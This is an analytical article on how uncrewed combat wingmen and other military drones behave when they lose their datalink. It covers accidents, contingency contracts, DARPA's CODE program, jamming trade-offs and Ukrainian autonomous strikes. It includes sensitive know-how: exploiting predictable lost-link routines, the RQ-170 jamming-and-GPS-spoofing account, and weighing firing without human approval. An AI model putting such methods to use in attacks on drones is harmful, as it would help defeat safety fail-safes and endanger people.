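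The link was in poor condition. General Atomics, which builds the Reaper, found a damaged connector on an antenna cable that had been replaced only ten days earlier. Because of the bad cable, the crew was using an antenna arrangement poorly suited to landing. The ground terminal was also misaligned, and its fiber-optic connection had degraded. The company could not determine why the uplink came back.

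The board did not count the lost-link logic among the causes, and it worked as designed. It makes sense for a fast-moving aircraft on a runway to climb away from people and buildings when it loses its link to the pilot, and to give the pilot control again once the link works. The accident happened because the aircraft did one straight after the other while the pilot's lever was still set for a landing.

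The crew's share of the blame is debatable. They had experienced link problems every day of their deployment, lost link was part of the standard preflight briefing, and the pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the MQ-9. The warnings included a loud beep, a red message and a change of camera. But only 15 seconds passed between the loss of the uplink and its return. Recordings show that the crew realized the aircraft was going around, but not that its lost-link logic was flying it. The design left little room for error because it required the crew to diagnose this and move a lever within those 15 seconds.

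ICAO's civil rule requires the remote pilot to act before normal control resumes. Under that rule, the Reaper would probably have kept climbing until the pilot was ready. Under the first edition of NATO's standard, the settings should be identical before and after a drone passes from one control station to another. The return of a lost link is a similar handover, from the aircraft's software to the pilot.

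A fighter pilot will not normally have a throttle lever for each wingman, so this exact accident is unlikely to recur, but an old order could cause similar trouble. Suppose a wingman has turned away from a threat while the link is down, and the cockpit system automatically resends the wingman's last task, which was to fly toward that threat. As in the accident, the software would be following a sensible rule with out-of-date input.

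### When the routine works, and when it doesn't

A Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, seems to have completed its lost-link routine in May 2022. ItaMilRadar's *Technical problem for a USAF Global Hawk* reports that the drone had flown from the Sigonella base in Sicily and was over Greece when it began transmitting 7600, the code for lost communications. It continued for about 40 minutes, then turned back toward Sigonella. Contact apparently returned over the Ionian Sea, and the drone resumed its mission, reaching the eastern Black Sea by early afternoon.

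ItaMilRadar is a plane-tracking website, so its account is an unofficial interpretation of radio signals. The 7600 code is also ambiguous. Crewed aircraft use it for a failed radio, but the FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) explains that Global Hawks would also use it for a lost link, because they had not been programmed to send 7400. Still, the flight path fits the lost-link routine well, in which the aircraft holds course, turns for home, then resumes once the crew is back in control.

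Another Reaper did not turn for home after its crew lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan on September 13, 2009. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. The US Air Force announced at the time that one of its crewed jets had shot the Reaper down over a remote area in the north. The commanders evidently considered an uncontrolled flight across a border worse than the certain loss of the aircraft, the same ranking of dangers as in NATO's standard.

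A software fault caused the third case. On August 2, 2010, a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from southern Maryland. It flew about 37 km toward Washington instead of following its stored procedure, and entered the restricted airspace around the capital before operators regained control, as the New York Times reported later that month. In both failures, the people responsible had a plan for a lost link but learned only by watching the aircraft that it was not following the plan.

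### Peacetime assumptions

In ordinary airspace, a drone that has lost its link mainly endangers other aircraft and people on the ground. Both are safer if everyone knows where it is going, because controllers can then clear its path and its crew knows where to point an antenna. Abandoning the mission usually loses little, perhaps some hours of video.

The first edition of NATO's standard explicitly excludes deliberate interference with the datalink, weapons release, supersonic flight, and flight in which the path is not set in advance or the crew cannot predict the aircraft's actions. Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, still lists deliberate interference as something the standard does not cover. National authorities can add their own requirements for all of these. But a wingman could face several of them on a single flight, so meeting the standard would show little about how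 well its lost-link behavior works in combat.

The routine is also designed for failures that moving or waiting can fix. Climbing gets an aircraft out from behind a mountain, but it may also give a jammer a clearer line of sight to the aircraft. Circling at a holding point gives a crew time to repair a cable, but an enemy can keep jamming until the aircraft runs out of fuel. An enemy who has worked out the stored route can also exploit the aircraft's predictable path.

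A wingman over hostile territory also has no controller to clear a path for it, and a transponder that reports a lost link reveals it to the enemy too. If the wingman keeps its transponder off, its own side's air defenses may see an unidentified jet approaching their base. They would need to know its return route in advance and be told whenever the route changed.

Keeping that route current would also be harder. A Reaper's two-person crew can check the emergency mission every hour and revise it as conditions change. A fighter pilot has a jet to fly and perhaps several wingmen to direct, and the safe way home may change within minutes as missile batteries move and other aircraft run low on fuel. Software or a controller elsewhere would probably have to do some of the updating, and both would need a working link to the wingman.

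Flying home also deprives the formation of the wingman's missiles and radar. If one jammer cuts the links to every wingman, they could all turn back, leaving the crewed fighters to continue without them.

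## What could a wingman do instead of flying home?

Planners could give a wingman several alternatives to flying home, which differ mainly in how much a person has decided before the link drops. They range from having the wingman fly back to its pilot to having it work out a new plan with other wingmen.

Some developers want a drone that loses contact to do more on its own instead of flying home. *Collaborative Autonomy*, a brochure from the Space Dynamics Laboratory in Utah, describes drones that use "progressively more advanced autonomous behaviors" as communications get worse. These are reconnaissance drones, though, and an unarmed drone that carries on with a bad plan usually does less damage than an armed one.

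### Six alternatives

The US Air Force is not known to have published a list of lost-link behaviors for its CCAs, so the table's entries are inferences from the wingman's jobs and research on other aircraft. "Locked" means the missiles cannot launch. The weapon settings are cautious because permission to fire is a separate question.

| Behavior | Trigger | Information needed | Weapons | Ends when | Main way it fails |
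|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoin the fighter | The timeout expires with the fighter nearby | The fighter's recent position, or a briefed meeting point | Locked | The pilot resumes control, or nobody is at the meeting point | The fighter has moved, or its pilot takes the approaching jet for an enemy |
| Hold at a safe point | The timeout expires and no task is urgent | A point and altitude that are still clear | Locked | The link returns, or time or fuel runs short | The point is no longer safe |
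| Pass to another controller | Another controller's signal still arrives | A list of authorized controllers and a way to verify them | Locked until the transfer is complete | The new controller accepts custody | Two people think they have custody, or nobody does |
| Finish the current task | The timeout expires during a task the pilot marked as safe to finish | The task's area, limits and end point | As set for the task, or locked | The task is done, or time or fuel runs short | The reason for the task has gone |
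| Switch to a briefed alternate task | A time or event named in the briefing | The alternate plan and an accurate clock | As set in the briefing, or locked | A time named in the briefing | Other aircraft are not following the same plan |
| Replan with other wingmen | The pilot's link fails, but wingmen can still exchange data | Shared data on threats, fuel and positions, plus the pilot's goals | Locked, unless a person gave authority beforehand | The pilot resumes control, or the group reaches a preset limit | The new plan is one the pilot would have rejected |

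The order is approximate. Finishing an intercept, for example, can leave more to the software than switching to a briefed patrol orbit.

To rejoin the fighter, the wingman has to find it. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, looked for hazards in a proposed flight test in which a neural network would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed jet. The network aims for a point that moves with the lead jet, at a set distance and angle from it, so the wingman needs regular reports of the lead's position and heading. If its estimate of either becomes too uncertain, it must follow a contingency plan. The researchers call writing such plans for every scenario "a non-trivial task". Their test assumed daylight, good weather and no enemy.

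The design also includes a safety filter that could help with any of the six behaviors. A separate program checks each command from the neural network and substitutes the closest safe one if the command would take the wingman too close to the lead or outside a set boundary. Without a datalink, the boundary check still works as long as the wingman can determine its own position, but the separation check works only if the wingman's own sensors can detect the lead.

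*DesCert* (2022), a paper on designing software for certification, gives a complete set of rules for a drone that holds at a safe point. After three seconds without a heartbeat signal, the drone flies to a preset rally point, circles and spends five seconds trying to restore steady contact. If it succeeds, it completes the mission. Otherwise, it flies back to its launch point. It counts the interruptions and goes home after the third, on the assumption that the link has become unreliable. This limit stops the drone from flying back and forth repeatedly between its task and the rally point. But in a war, an enemy who learned of the rule could send the drone home with three short bursts of jamming.

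Passing a wingman to another controller can change its job. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares control by a fighter pilot, who can react quickly to nearby events, with control by a command center, which has a wider view. In one of its scenarios, F-35s and CCAs are hunting enemy aircraft when the command center learns of an attack on a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The center sends the CCAs to defend it, which leaves the F-35s at greater risk. If the F-35s' links were jammed at the time, their pilots might not know their wingmen had left.

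Finishing the current task is the easiest behavior to program. In *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023), an aircraft without a link keeps following the last objectives it received until it lands or the link returns. The pilot can predict what the aircraft will do but cannot cancel its orders. For example, a wingman ordered to escort a radar plane might keep guarding the plane's patrol area after the plane has left.

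Replanning adds the risk that each aircraft guesses wrongly about what the others are doing. In a scenario from *An ASP-Based Architecture for Autonomous UAVs in Dynamic Environments* (2014), two drones photograph targets beyond the range of a chain of radio relays, and one of them carries the pictures back. When that drone reaches the point where it should regain contact with its base, it gets no signal. It infers from which relays are silent that three have probably failed, and it plans to fly closer to the base, assuming that its partner is still following the original plan. The partner has evidently changed plans too, because the drones later meet, "unexpectedly for both". A surprise meeting would be much more dangerous for two jets closing at 500 meters a second.

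### How pilots handle silence

Fighter pilots prepare for failed radios and deliberate radio silence. When they are close together, they use visual signals. The U.S. Air Force standardizes these in its *Aircrew Quick Reference to Aircraft Cockpit and Formation Flight Signals* (2018). A pilot slowly rocks the wings to tell the others to re-form or tighten the formation. Rapid, shallow rocking means "attention", and swinging the tail from side to side means "loosen formation".

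A pilot with a broken radio can also signal whether the receiver or the transmitter has failed. The pilot taps the earphone or microphone, then moves a hand back and forth beside the ear for a dead receiver, or up and down in front of the face for a dead transmitter. With these signals, a pilot can quickly identify a one-way failure, which a wingman's software may struggle to do.

The Air Force's guide warns that sun glint on the canopy can make the signals impossible to see, and it tells pilots to use the radio if the signals cause confusion. Pilots also have to be near each other to use the signals. Navy Flight Manuals' *Hand Signals*, a repost of a training manual, describes a student who ends up on a different frequency from the lead aircraft. If the two can't find each other on the radio, the student rejoins in close formation and the lead gives the new frequency by hand signal.

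An uncrewed wingman could perhaps use a camera to recognize a wing rock, if its software could tell a slow one from a fast one, and it could rock its own wings in reply. A wingman 70 km ahead of its pilot would have to fly back before it could use these signals.

Timed plans work at any distance. Two pilots might agree that if they cannot talk, one will turn toward a target at 14:20 and the other will leave the area at 14:25. Clock times are also better than a plan that starts when the link fails, because the pilot and the wingman may not detect the failure at the same time. If jamming blocks only the wingman's reports, the pilot might assume the backup plan has started while the wingman, still receiving heartbeats, continues its patrol.

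A comm-out contract combines these methods. Before flight, the members of a formation agree on what each will do if they cannot communicate. The contract can set signals, times, meeting points, altitudes and limits.

### Contracts for uncrewed wingmen

The idea of giving CCAs such contracts has been public since at least 2022, when Penney's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* recommended that the Air Force develop contracts like those human pilots use. A wing rock might signal a CCA to rejoin, or another cue might switch it to an alternate plan that coordinates the aircraft by precise timing. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, works at the Mitchell Institute, a research organization that promotes air and space power.

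Penney argued that the mission objective, the rules of engagement (orders on when force is allowed) and the briefing would together limit what the aircraft could do, and so provide "a degree of control". It is disputable whether that amounts to command. The proposal also depends on people understanding the limits of the CCA's autonomy and writing a contract that is realistic within them.

That condition is hard to meet. Penney described machine learning as "notoriously opaque" to the people who would fight alongside it, and warned that software can misread an unfamiliar situation. A flight lead who sends a human wingman to investigate a possible threat can rely on their shared training and understanding of the plan. To give pilots a similar basis for relying on CCAs, Penney wanted them involved in development and equipped with tools for planning, rehearsing and reviewing missions with the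 software.

Competition among software suppliers could make this harder, because two companies' programs might fly the same aircraft differently when given an instruction such as "guard the southern sector". A contract for an uncrewed wingman would probably have to define the sector's edges, how close the wingman may come to other aircraft and when it must leave. Penney's proposal was a recommendation and was not based on a flight test of such a contract.

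### Mosaic Tiger and the use of published orders

The Air Force has practiced for a similar problem on a larger scale, in which units lose contact with headquarters. Air Force Times' *Air Force practices operating from cut off bases in fierce future war* (2025) reports that the 23rd Wing, from Moody Air Force Base in Georgia, held exercise Mosaic Tiger 26-1 across Florida and Georgia from November 12 to 21, 2025. The wing practiced keeping its aircraft flying without outside reinforcements, supplies or communications.

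Moody Air Force Base's *Moody AFB demonstrates airpower sustainment without communication during Mosaic Tiger 26-1* describes the 74th Fighter Squadron's fallback plan for losing communications. The operations center publishes an air tasking order, which assigns missions to units, 72 hours ahead, so the squadron could keep flying for three days without new direction, Lieutenant Colonel Nathan Frey of the squadron said. After that, it would switch to orders that give only the broad intent and work out the details with neighboring units. Lieutenant Colonel David Pool, who commanded the squadron's deployed force, said that nothing changes for him when communications go down.

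Despite its title, the article describes leaders discussing a hypothetical outage. The outage was between the squadron and its operations center, not between aircraft in flight. The exercise is therefore evidence of how Air Force officers expect to handle lost communications, but not of how well a wingman would perform without its datalink.

An aircraft can easily store a schedule, but the plan for the fourth day depends on people who understand why the missions matter and can still talk to their neighbors. A wingman's software would have to replace those people. Lieutenant Colonel Aaron Knight, the wing's chief of staff, said in Moody Air Force Base's *Airmen showcase mission command during Mosaic Tiger 26-1* that mission command, which means giving subordinates a goal and leaving the method to them, "only works when Airmen understand the commander's intent".

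### How quickly information ages

A wingman's record of where other aircraft are can become useless within minutes. A friendly jet flying at 250 meters a second may be anywhere within 2.5 km of its last reported position after 10 seconds, and anywhere within 30 km after two minutes. The area to search grows with the square of the time, from about 20 square kilometers to more than 2,800.

These circles are outer limits, because a jet cannot reverse instantly. In a hard turn at five times the force of gravity, it needs about 16 seconds to turn around. After two minutes, though, it could be about 26 km behind its last reported position. Software can narrow the search by assuming that the jet kept its heading, which works for a transport plane but is a poor guess for a fighter under attack.

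To manage this, Hobbs and colleagues require every element of a position report to come from the same moment, the wingman to tolerate small delays, and a contingency plan to take over when the uncertainty exceeds a limit. If that limit were 5 km, a figure chosen here for illustration, a jet flying at 250 meters a second would reach it in 20 seconds. A wingman that waited 30 seconds before starting its lost-link behavior would by then be past that limit, so it would do better to head for a meeting point agreed with the pilot beforehand than for the fighter's last position.

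The wingman's own radar mainly updates the position and speed of what it sees, and may not reveal that an object's identity or status has changed. In the running example, the southern wingman was tracking an unidentified aircraft when the link dropped. A minute later, the F-22 pilot might learn from a radar plane that the aircraft is a damaged friendly jet whose radio and transponder have failed, or that it is hostile and another fighter has already fired at it. In either case, the wingman would still be tracking the aircraft accurately but would have it listed as unidentified.

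A precise position can make an aircraft's identity label look more reliable than it is. Designers could reduce this risk by giving identity and position separate time stamps, and by making the label expire after a set period even if the radar is still tracking the aircraft.

### A timeline for the southern wingman

Suppose the F-22 is 100 km behind the southern wingman when the link drops. A jammer 200 km ahead of the wingman is blocking orders and reports. Before takeoff, the planners agreed to the following contract. Its numbers are all invented, and its times are in minutes and seconds after the last valid heartbeat.

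| Time | What the wingman does | What the contract asks of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Receives the last heartbeat and continues its patrol | Nothing yet |
| 0:10 | Enters the lost-link state, locks its missiles, circles and listens | Note the time of the last report |
| 0:30 | Tries other paths: a satellite, the northern wingman as a relay, then a radar plane | Listen on the same links |
| 1:00 | Flies toward a briefed point near the F-22 to regain contact | Stay near that point until 3:30 |
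| 3:30 | Goes to the briefed alternate, an orbit that covers the F-22's route home | Keep out of the wingman's assigned altitudes |
| 20:00, or earlier if fuel is low | Leaves for base along a briefed route | Expect no further help from the wingman |

Trying the links in a fixed order follows existing military practice. Planners list a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency path, and BBN's switching system, PACE4ACE, is named after that sequence, according to ASDNews' *BBN Technologies unveils autoswitching system that keeps critical data alive* (2026).

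Moving to regain contact could work here. With the radios and jammer from the earlier jamming example, the wingman has to fly back about 28 km before orders reach it. At 250 meters a second, and allowing for a hard turn, that happens at about 3:10. The pilot starts receiving reports much sooner, after the wingman has flown about 5 km, and so can tell that it is returning. This assumes the F-22 stays near the agreed point. If the F-22 flew away at the same speed, the wingman would not get any closer.

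The maneuver turns the wingman away from the unidentified aircraft. Unless the wingman also has rear-facing sensors, it loses the track when the pilot may need it most. Staying near a fixed point also makes the F-22 easier for an enemy to find, so its pilot might reasonably decide to break the contract.

Low fuel may force the wingman to end its alternate task before the time limit. Suppose it has 1,200 kg of fuel left at time zero and burns 20 kg a minute. The alternate orbit is 500 km from base, and the flight back takes about 33 minutes and burns 667 kg. With a reserve of 200 kg, the wingman must leave when it has 867 kg left, about 16 minutes 40 seconds after time zero.

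The fuel limit also has to be one that no signal can reset. If the link keeps returning for a few seconds, the sequence could restart each time and never reach the alternate task, but the fuel limit would still bring the aircraft home. When the link returns for good, the wingman should continue its current step until the pilot gives or confirms an order, to avoid the kind of abrupt handover that wrecked the Reaper at Kanoya.

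The pilot can use the contract to estimate roughly where a silent wingman should be, but not to confirm that it is still flying or that its timer started when the pilot assumed it did.

### CODE, an early attempt at replanning

If the two wingmen in the example could still exchange data, one might keep its radar on the unidentified aircraft while the other flew back to act as a relay. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent several years on software for this kind of cooperation in a program called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE).

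DARPA's *CODE* describes a design in which one person would supervise a whole group of drones, at a time when a single military drone typically needed a pilot, a sensor operator and a team of analysts. The drones would continually assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions for the supervisor to approve or reject. They would also adapt if an enemy shot some of them down or a new threat appeared. The software also had to work without the supervisor's decisions when the link was lost.

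Separate teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon modified RQ-23 Tigershark drones so that CODE could control their direction, altitude, speed and sensors, then used them in an early round of flights at China Lake, California. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), the agency then chose Raytheon to finish the software.

In the next tests, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, drones operated without communications or GPS for extended periods. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of trials with up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. A human commander gave the group its objectives. After the testers degraded or cut communications, the drones continued without live direction. They searched for targets, including some not in the plan, and carried out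 mock attacks against simulated air defenses.

In February 2019, six Tigersharks and up to 14 simulated aircraft flew four final demonstration runs at Yuma. According to DARPA (2019), earlier drones would revert to their last programmed mission if they lost contact, but CODE's drones could share information and adjust. An Air Force adviser described their tactics as "play-based", meaning that engineers could add new plays for new missions, as a coach adds to a playbook, so the drones' replanning drew partly on choices people had made in advance.

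The tests showed that a group of drones could continue a shared task without live human direction. But DARPA's announcements did not include success rates or figures for how often the drones chose a wrong target. The drones also still exchanged small amounts of data with one another, so the tests provide little evidence of what a wingman could do if jamming cut it off completely.

Another limitation is that the Tigersharks had about one-tenth the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, and the simulated threats were scaled to match. Two minutes after its last report, a jet could be up to 30 km from its last position, while an aircraft flying at one-tenth of that speed could be up to 3 km away. The drones' information therefore went out of date much more slowly than a combat wingman's would.

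Naval Air Systems Command took over the software when DARPA's program ended in 2019. The following year, CODE flew on a much faster aircraft, the Avenger jet. GA-ASI (2020), the General Atomics company that makes the Avenger, reported that the software controlled the jet for more than two hours on October 28, 2020. An operator set the objectives, and the Avenger searched for airborne targets together with five simulated aircraft. The flight showed that CODE could run on a jet, but the company did not report cutting the operator's link, so we can't tell from this flight how the jet would behave without contact.

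CODE was government-owned software that engineers could move from one type of aircraft to another. The Air Force's common standard for CCA software follows a similar policy, but that does not show today's wingmen use any of CODE's software or its lost-link behavior.

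## How does jamming change which behavior is the safer choice?

An enemy chooses when to jam a datalink, whereas an accidental fault such as a loose cable happens at random. An enemy who knows what a wingman does when it loses its link can therefore trigger that behavior at the worst moment.

If wingmen fly home when they lose the link, a jammer can take them out of the fight without anyone firing at them. If they keep following their last orders, the enemy can set a trap. Suppose a decoy flies past the southern wingman in the running example, and the F-22 pilot orders the wingman to follow it. The enemy then jams the link, and the decoy leads the wingman over a missile battery. The pilot might learn about the battery from another aircraft but cannot call the wingman back. The enemy also benefits if the pilot's side changes its plan and the wingman never hears about it.

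An enemy could learn the rule by jamming the link briefly and watching on radar which way the wingmen turn. It could also learn the rule from wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators examined a Russian attack drone and found its object-recognition software unencrypted and still readable. Encryption would make such software harder to read, but an enemy could still watch how the aircraft behave.

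### Continue or return

A simple comparison shows when a wingman should continue:

value of the task × chance it is still right > harm of a wrong act × chance of a wrong act

In this comparison, going home or not firing counts as zero. The numbers below are invented and are based on the assumption that an action is either right or wrong, so the chances of being right and wrong add up to 100 percent.

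| Action | Value if right | Harm if wrong | Chance it is right | Expected value | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a sensor patrol | 10 | 5 | 90% | 9 | 0.5 | Continue |
| Fire a missile at a tracked aircraft | 30 | 1,000 | 95% | 28.5 | 50 | Hold fire |

The missile shot is more likely to be right than the patrol and is worth three times as much, but it is still the worse choice. A mistaken shot could kill a friendly pilot, while a misplaced patrol mostly wastes fuel and puts an uncrewed aircraft at some risk.

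The break-even chance is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the value. It is 5/15, or about 33 percent, for the patrol and 1,000/1,030, or about 97 percent, for the shot. If the chance that the patrol is still useful starts at 90 percent and falls by 10 percentage points every five minutes, the wingman should leave after about 28 minutes, which planners could set as a time limit.

One aircraft can follow both answers by continuing its patrol with its missiles locked against firing. The Cipher Brief's *autonomy on the battlefield* draws a similar contrast between an order to search an area and an order to destroy targets there. It gives the order to destroy as an example for intense fighting with no civilians present, and predicts that commanders will base the choice heavily on risk.

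Finding the numbers is the hard part. Software might estimate how old a track is, but it can't reliably estimate the chance that the pilot would have changed the plan. People also have to decide how much harm a wrong act does, and they may disagree.

### How the rule affects the jammer

Peacetime flights can understate the chance of losing the link in combat, because a rule that sends aircraft home when they lose it gives an enemy a reason to jam. If 2 percent of patrols lose the link and fly home, the rule reduces the average score by 0.2 points per patrol. If the enemy responds by jamming half of all patrols, the reduction grows to 5 points.

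The table shows what the enemy gains by jamming one wingman, assuming each point one side loses goes to the other. With a working link, the pilot can move a misplaced patrol and cancel a mistaken shot.

| Lost-link rule | Value with a working link | Value under jamming | Enemy's gain from jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol: fly home | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Patrol: continue | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Shot: hold fire | 28.5 | 0 | 28.5 |
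| Shot: fire | 28.5 | −21.5 | 50 |

A powerful jamming transmitter reveals its own position and can disrupt friendly radios. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said that Ukrainian jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Suppose these drawbacks lose the enemy 15 points. Jamming four patrolling wingmen is then worthwhile if they fly home, because the enemy gains 40 points, but not if they continue, because it gains only 6.

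For the missile shot, letting the wingman fire after it loses its datalink, rather than making it hold fire, encourages jamming. An enemy who knew that wingmen without a link fired at unidentified aircraft might jam them just as friendly jets were crossing their path.

An enemy who chooses when to jam can also lower the chance that the wingman's task is still right. If jamming starts just as the pilot is about to move the patrol, that chance might be 30 percent instead of 90. The expected value of staying is then 3 and the expected harm 3.5, so the wingman should leave. Planners could make the timing harder to exploit by secretly changing the rule between missions. But pilots would then have to remember the day's rule, and one who got it wrong might meet a wingman in an unexpected place.

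### What jamming has done to drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's small attack drones, which a pilot steers by live video, face constant jamming. A 2025 CSIS study, based on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and US drone makers, describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 meters. In combat, onboard software can recognize a target from an average of 1 km away. The pilot can therefore confirm the target and lock the drone onto it before it reaches the jamming, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself.

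VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, also has a simpler way to handle jamming on the way to the target. The pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has flown through the jammed area. The pilot then resumes control, looks for a target and locks on.

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. One or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. These figures come from interviews, not a controlled trial, and they don't isolate the effect of jamming, because the software also helps with unskilled piloting, video delays of two to three seconds and hills that block the signal. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time, so the software presumably helps them less.

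In August 2026, the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал reported that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could finish an attack after Russian jamming cut the link (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that pilots still flew manually for most of the mission, until a neural network took over for the final approach.

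Russia has gone further with the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. In July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, described one that had struck a Ukrainian facility. It carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna, according to Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*. Without a control link, such a drone never enters the lost-link state.

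On July 6, a Molniya drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to New York Times findings reported in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that its operators had programmed it to destroy the station's propane tanks. The drone had no link to an operator. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. An operator with a working video link might have steered around the building or called off the attack.

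Jamming can also make a drone that continues its mission more dangerous to bystanders. In December 2026, Beskrestnov said that Russian drones knocked off target by Ukrainian defenses over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). In the calculation above, striking this way makes sense only for a force that gives little weight to the harm of hitting the wrong place.

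Some drones resist jamming without autonomy by trailing a fiber-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands in place of a radio signal. Such drones made up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard was using by September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. The evidence from Ukraine therefore shows that jamming pushes armies toward whatever a jammer cannot stop, including cables that keep the pilot in control.

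### From attack drones to fighter-sized jets

Jamming puts pressure on jets too. A force whose wingmen can do useful work without a link loses less to a jammer, and its enemy will look for decoys and other ways to fool the software instead. But a wingman can't be connected to a fighter by a 70 km cable, so planners have fewer ways to keep the pilot in contact with it.

The Ukrainian drones' success rates don't carry over to wingmen. Those drones attack ground targets that a camera can see, and CSIS notes that they hit within a "reasonable radius" instead of at an exact point. A wingman may have only a radar track of an aircraft beyond visual range, and its main difficulty is telling whose aircraft that is. It also shares the sky with friendly crews, costs far more than an attack drone, and is supposed to return.

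The last part of a small drone's attack is most like the flight of a missile. An AIM-120 has its own radar and can complete its attack without further guidance once it is close enough to its target. In both cases a person can choose the target beforehand, and the machine completes a short, narrow task. An isolated wingman, by contrast, might spend 20 minutes in a changing battle and meet aircraft that nobody had assessed before it lost its link. Ukraine's experience is therefore better evidence for letting a weapon finish an attack on a target its operator has chosen than for letting a wingman choose its own target.

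### The captured RQ-170

In December 2011, Iranian state television showed a secret US stealth drone, the RQ-170 Sentinel, that appeared almost intact. If Iran's account is true, the incident shows how an enemy can use an aircraft's lost-link routine against its owner.

In the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer described a two-step attack that did not require breaking into the drone's encrypted command link. First, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. Then they sent false GPS signals so that it landed near Kashmar, about 225 km inside Iran, as if it were at its home base in Afghanistan. The two places were at almost the same altitude, the engineer said, but an error of a few meters damaged the drone's underside.

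Fox News reported that US officials blamed a malfunction and that one called the hijacking claim "ludicrous". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, US and NATO officials said operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over western Afghanistan. Iran's story also changed. According to an update to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011), some early reports from Iran suggested its forces had shot the drone down, before the Fars news agency credited an electronic warfare unit.

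Outside experts disagreed too. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Christian Science Monitor that sending a drone off course with false GPS data was possible but not easy. In *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011), the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith doubted the engineer's story. In *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone* (2011), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the malfunction story unconvincing. In his view, the pictures showed a drone that had neither crashed nor been hit, and it would have returned home if its fail-safes had worked.

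Sources disagree about what the RQ-170's software did after losing its link. A defense analyst quoted by the blog bokhdefence (2011) said that the drone would fly back to its starting point and land by itself. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) says that it would circle until the link returned, because wind and traffic make an unsupervised landing too uncertain. If it circled, false GPS signals might have moved the circle but would not by themselves have made the drone land.

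The case gives planners a specific attack to test for, in which jamming triggers a known lost-link routine and spoofing then steers the drone. It doesn't prove that the attack works, because nobody has publicly established whether Iran jammed the link, whether it spoofed the GPS or how the drone reached the ground in such good condition. A wingman could guard against the spoofing by checking its GPS position against other sensors. Russia's Geran attack drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

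### The case for a tether, and the reply

Some writers call the link between a person and an autonomous machine a tether. In *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, Schwencke (2026) argues that the preference for a human on the loop is more than a moral one.

There are practical reasons to agree. A pilot may know about a change of plan or recognize a trap that the software misses. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone flies a jammed mission, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterward. Commanders would then struggle to learn why an attack went wrong. A force that gives up its links may also just replace its vulnerability to jamming with new ones, because autonomy gives enemies other targets. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that enemies can corrupt the software's training data or feed its sensors deceptive inputs.

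A working link doesn't guarantee good human judgment, though. ARI also argues that people supervising fast machines end up rubber-stamping the machines' decisions, because they have little time and tend to trust the computer.

The argument against a tether is that an enemy can disable a force by attacking the link it depends on. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, warns that if the United States relies on such links, it will field systems that "collapse the moment the battlefield cuts the cord". Andrew Metrick, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that China and Russia see US communications as a key target. He told a conference that "we should take it as a given" that those communications will fail in places (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*).

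The reply is strongest for tasks like the patrol. If a patrol stops whenever the link fails, the enemy gains 10 points for each wingman, compared with only 1.5 if it continues. The case for a tether is stronger for a missile shot at an uncertain target, because firing without the pilot does more expected harm than good. But if the wingman holds fire, the enemy still gains 28.5 points by jamming it when it was about to take a good shot. No lost-link setting in the example prevents that loss. To reduce it, the force would need a link that is harder to jam, a surer way to identify the target or a pilot who approves the shot before the jamming starts.

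## What have current wingman programs shown about operating without a link?

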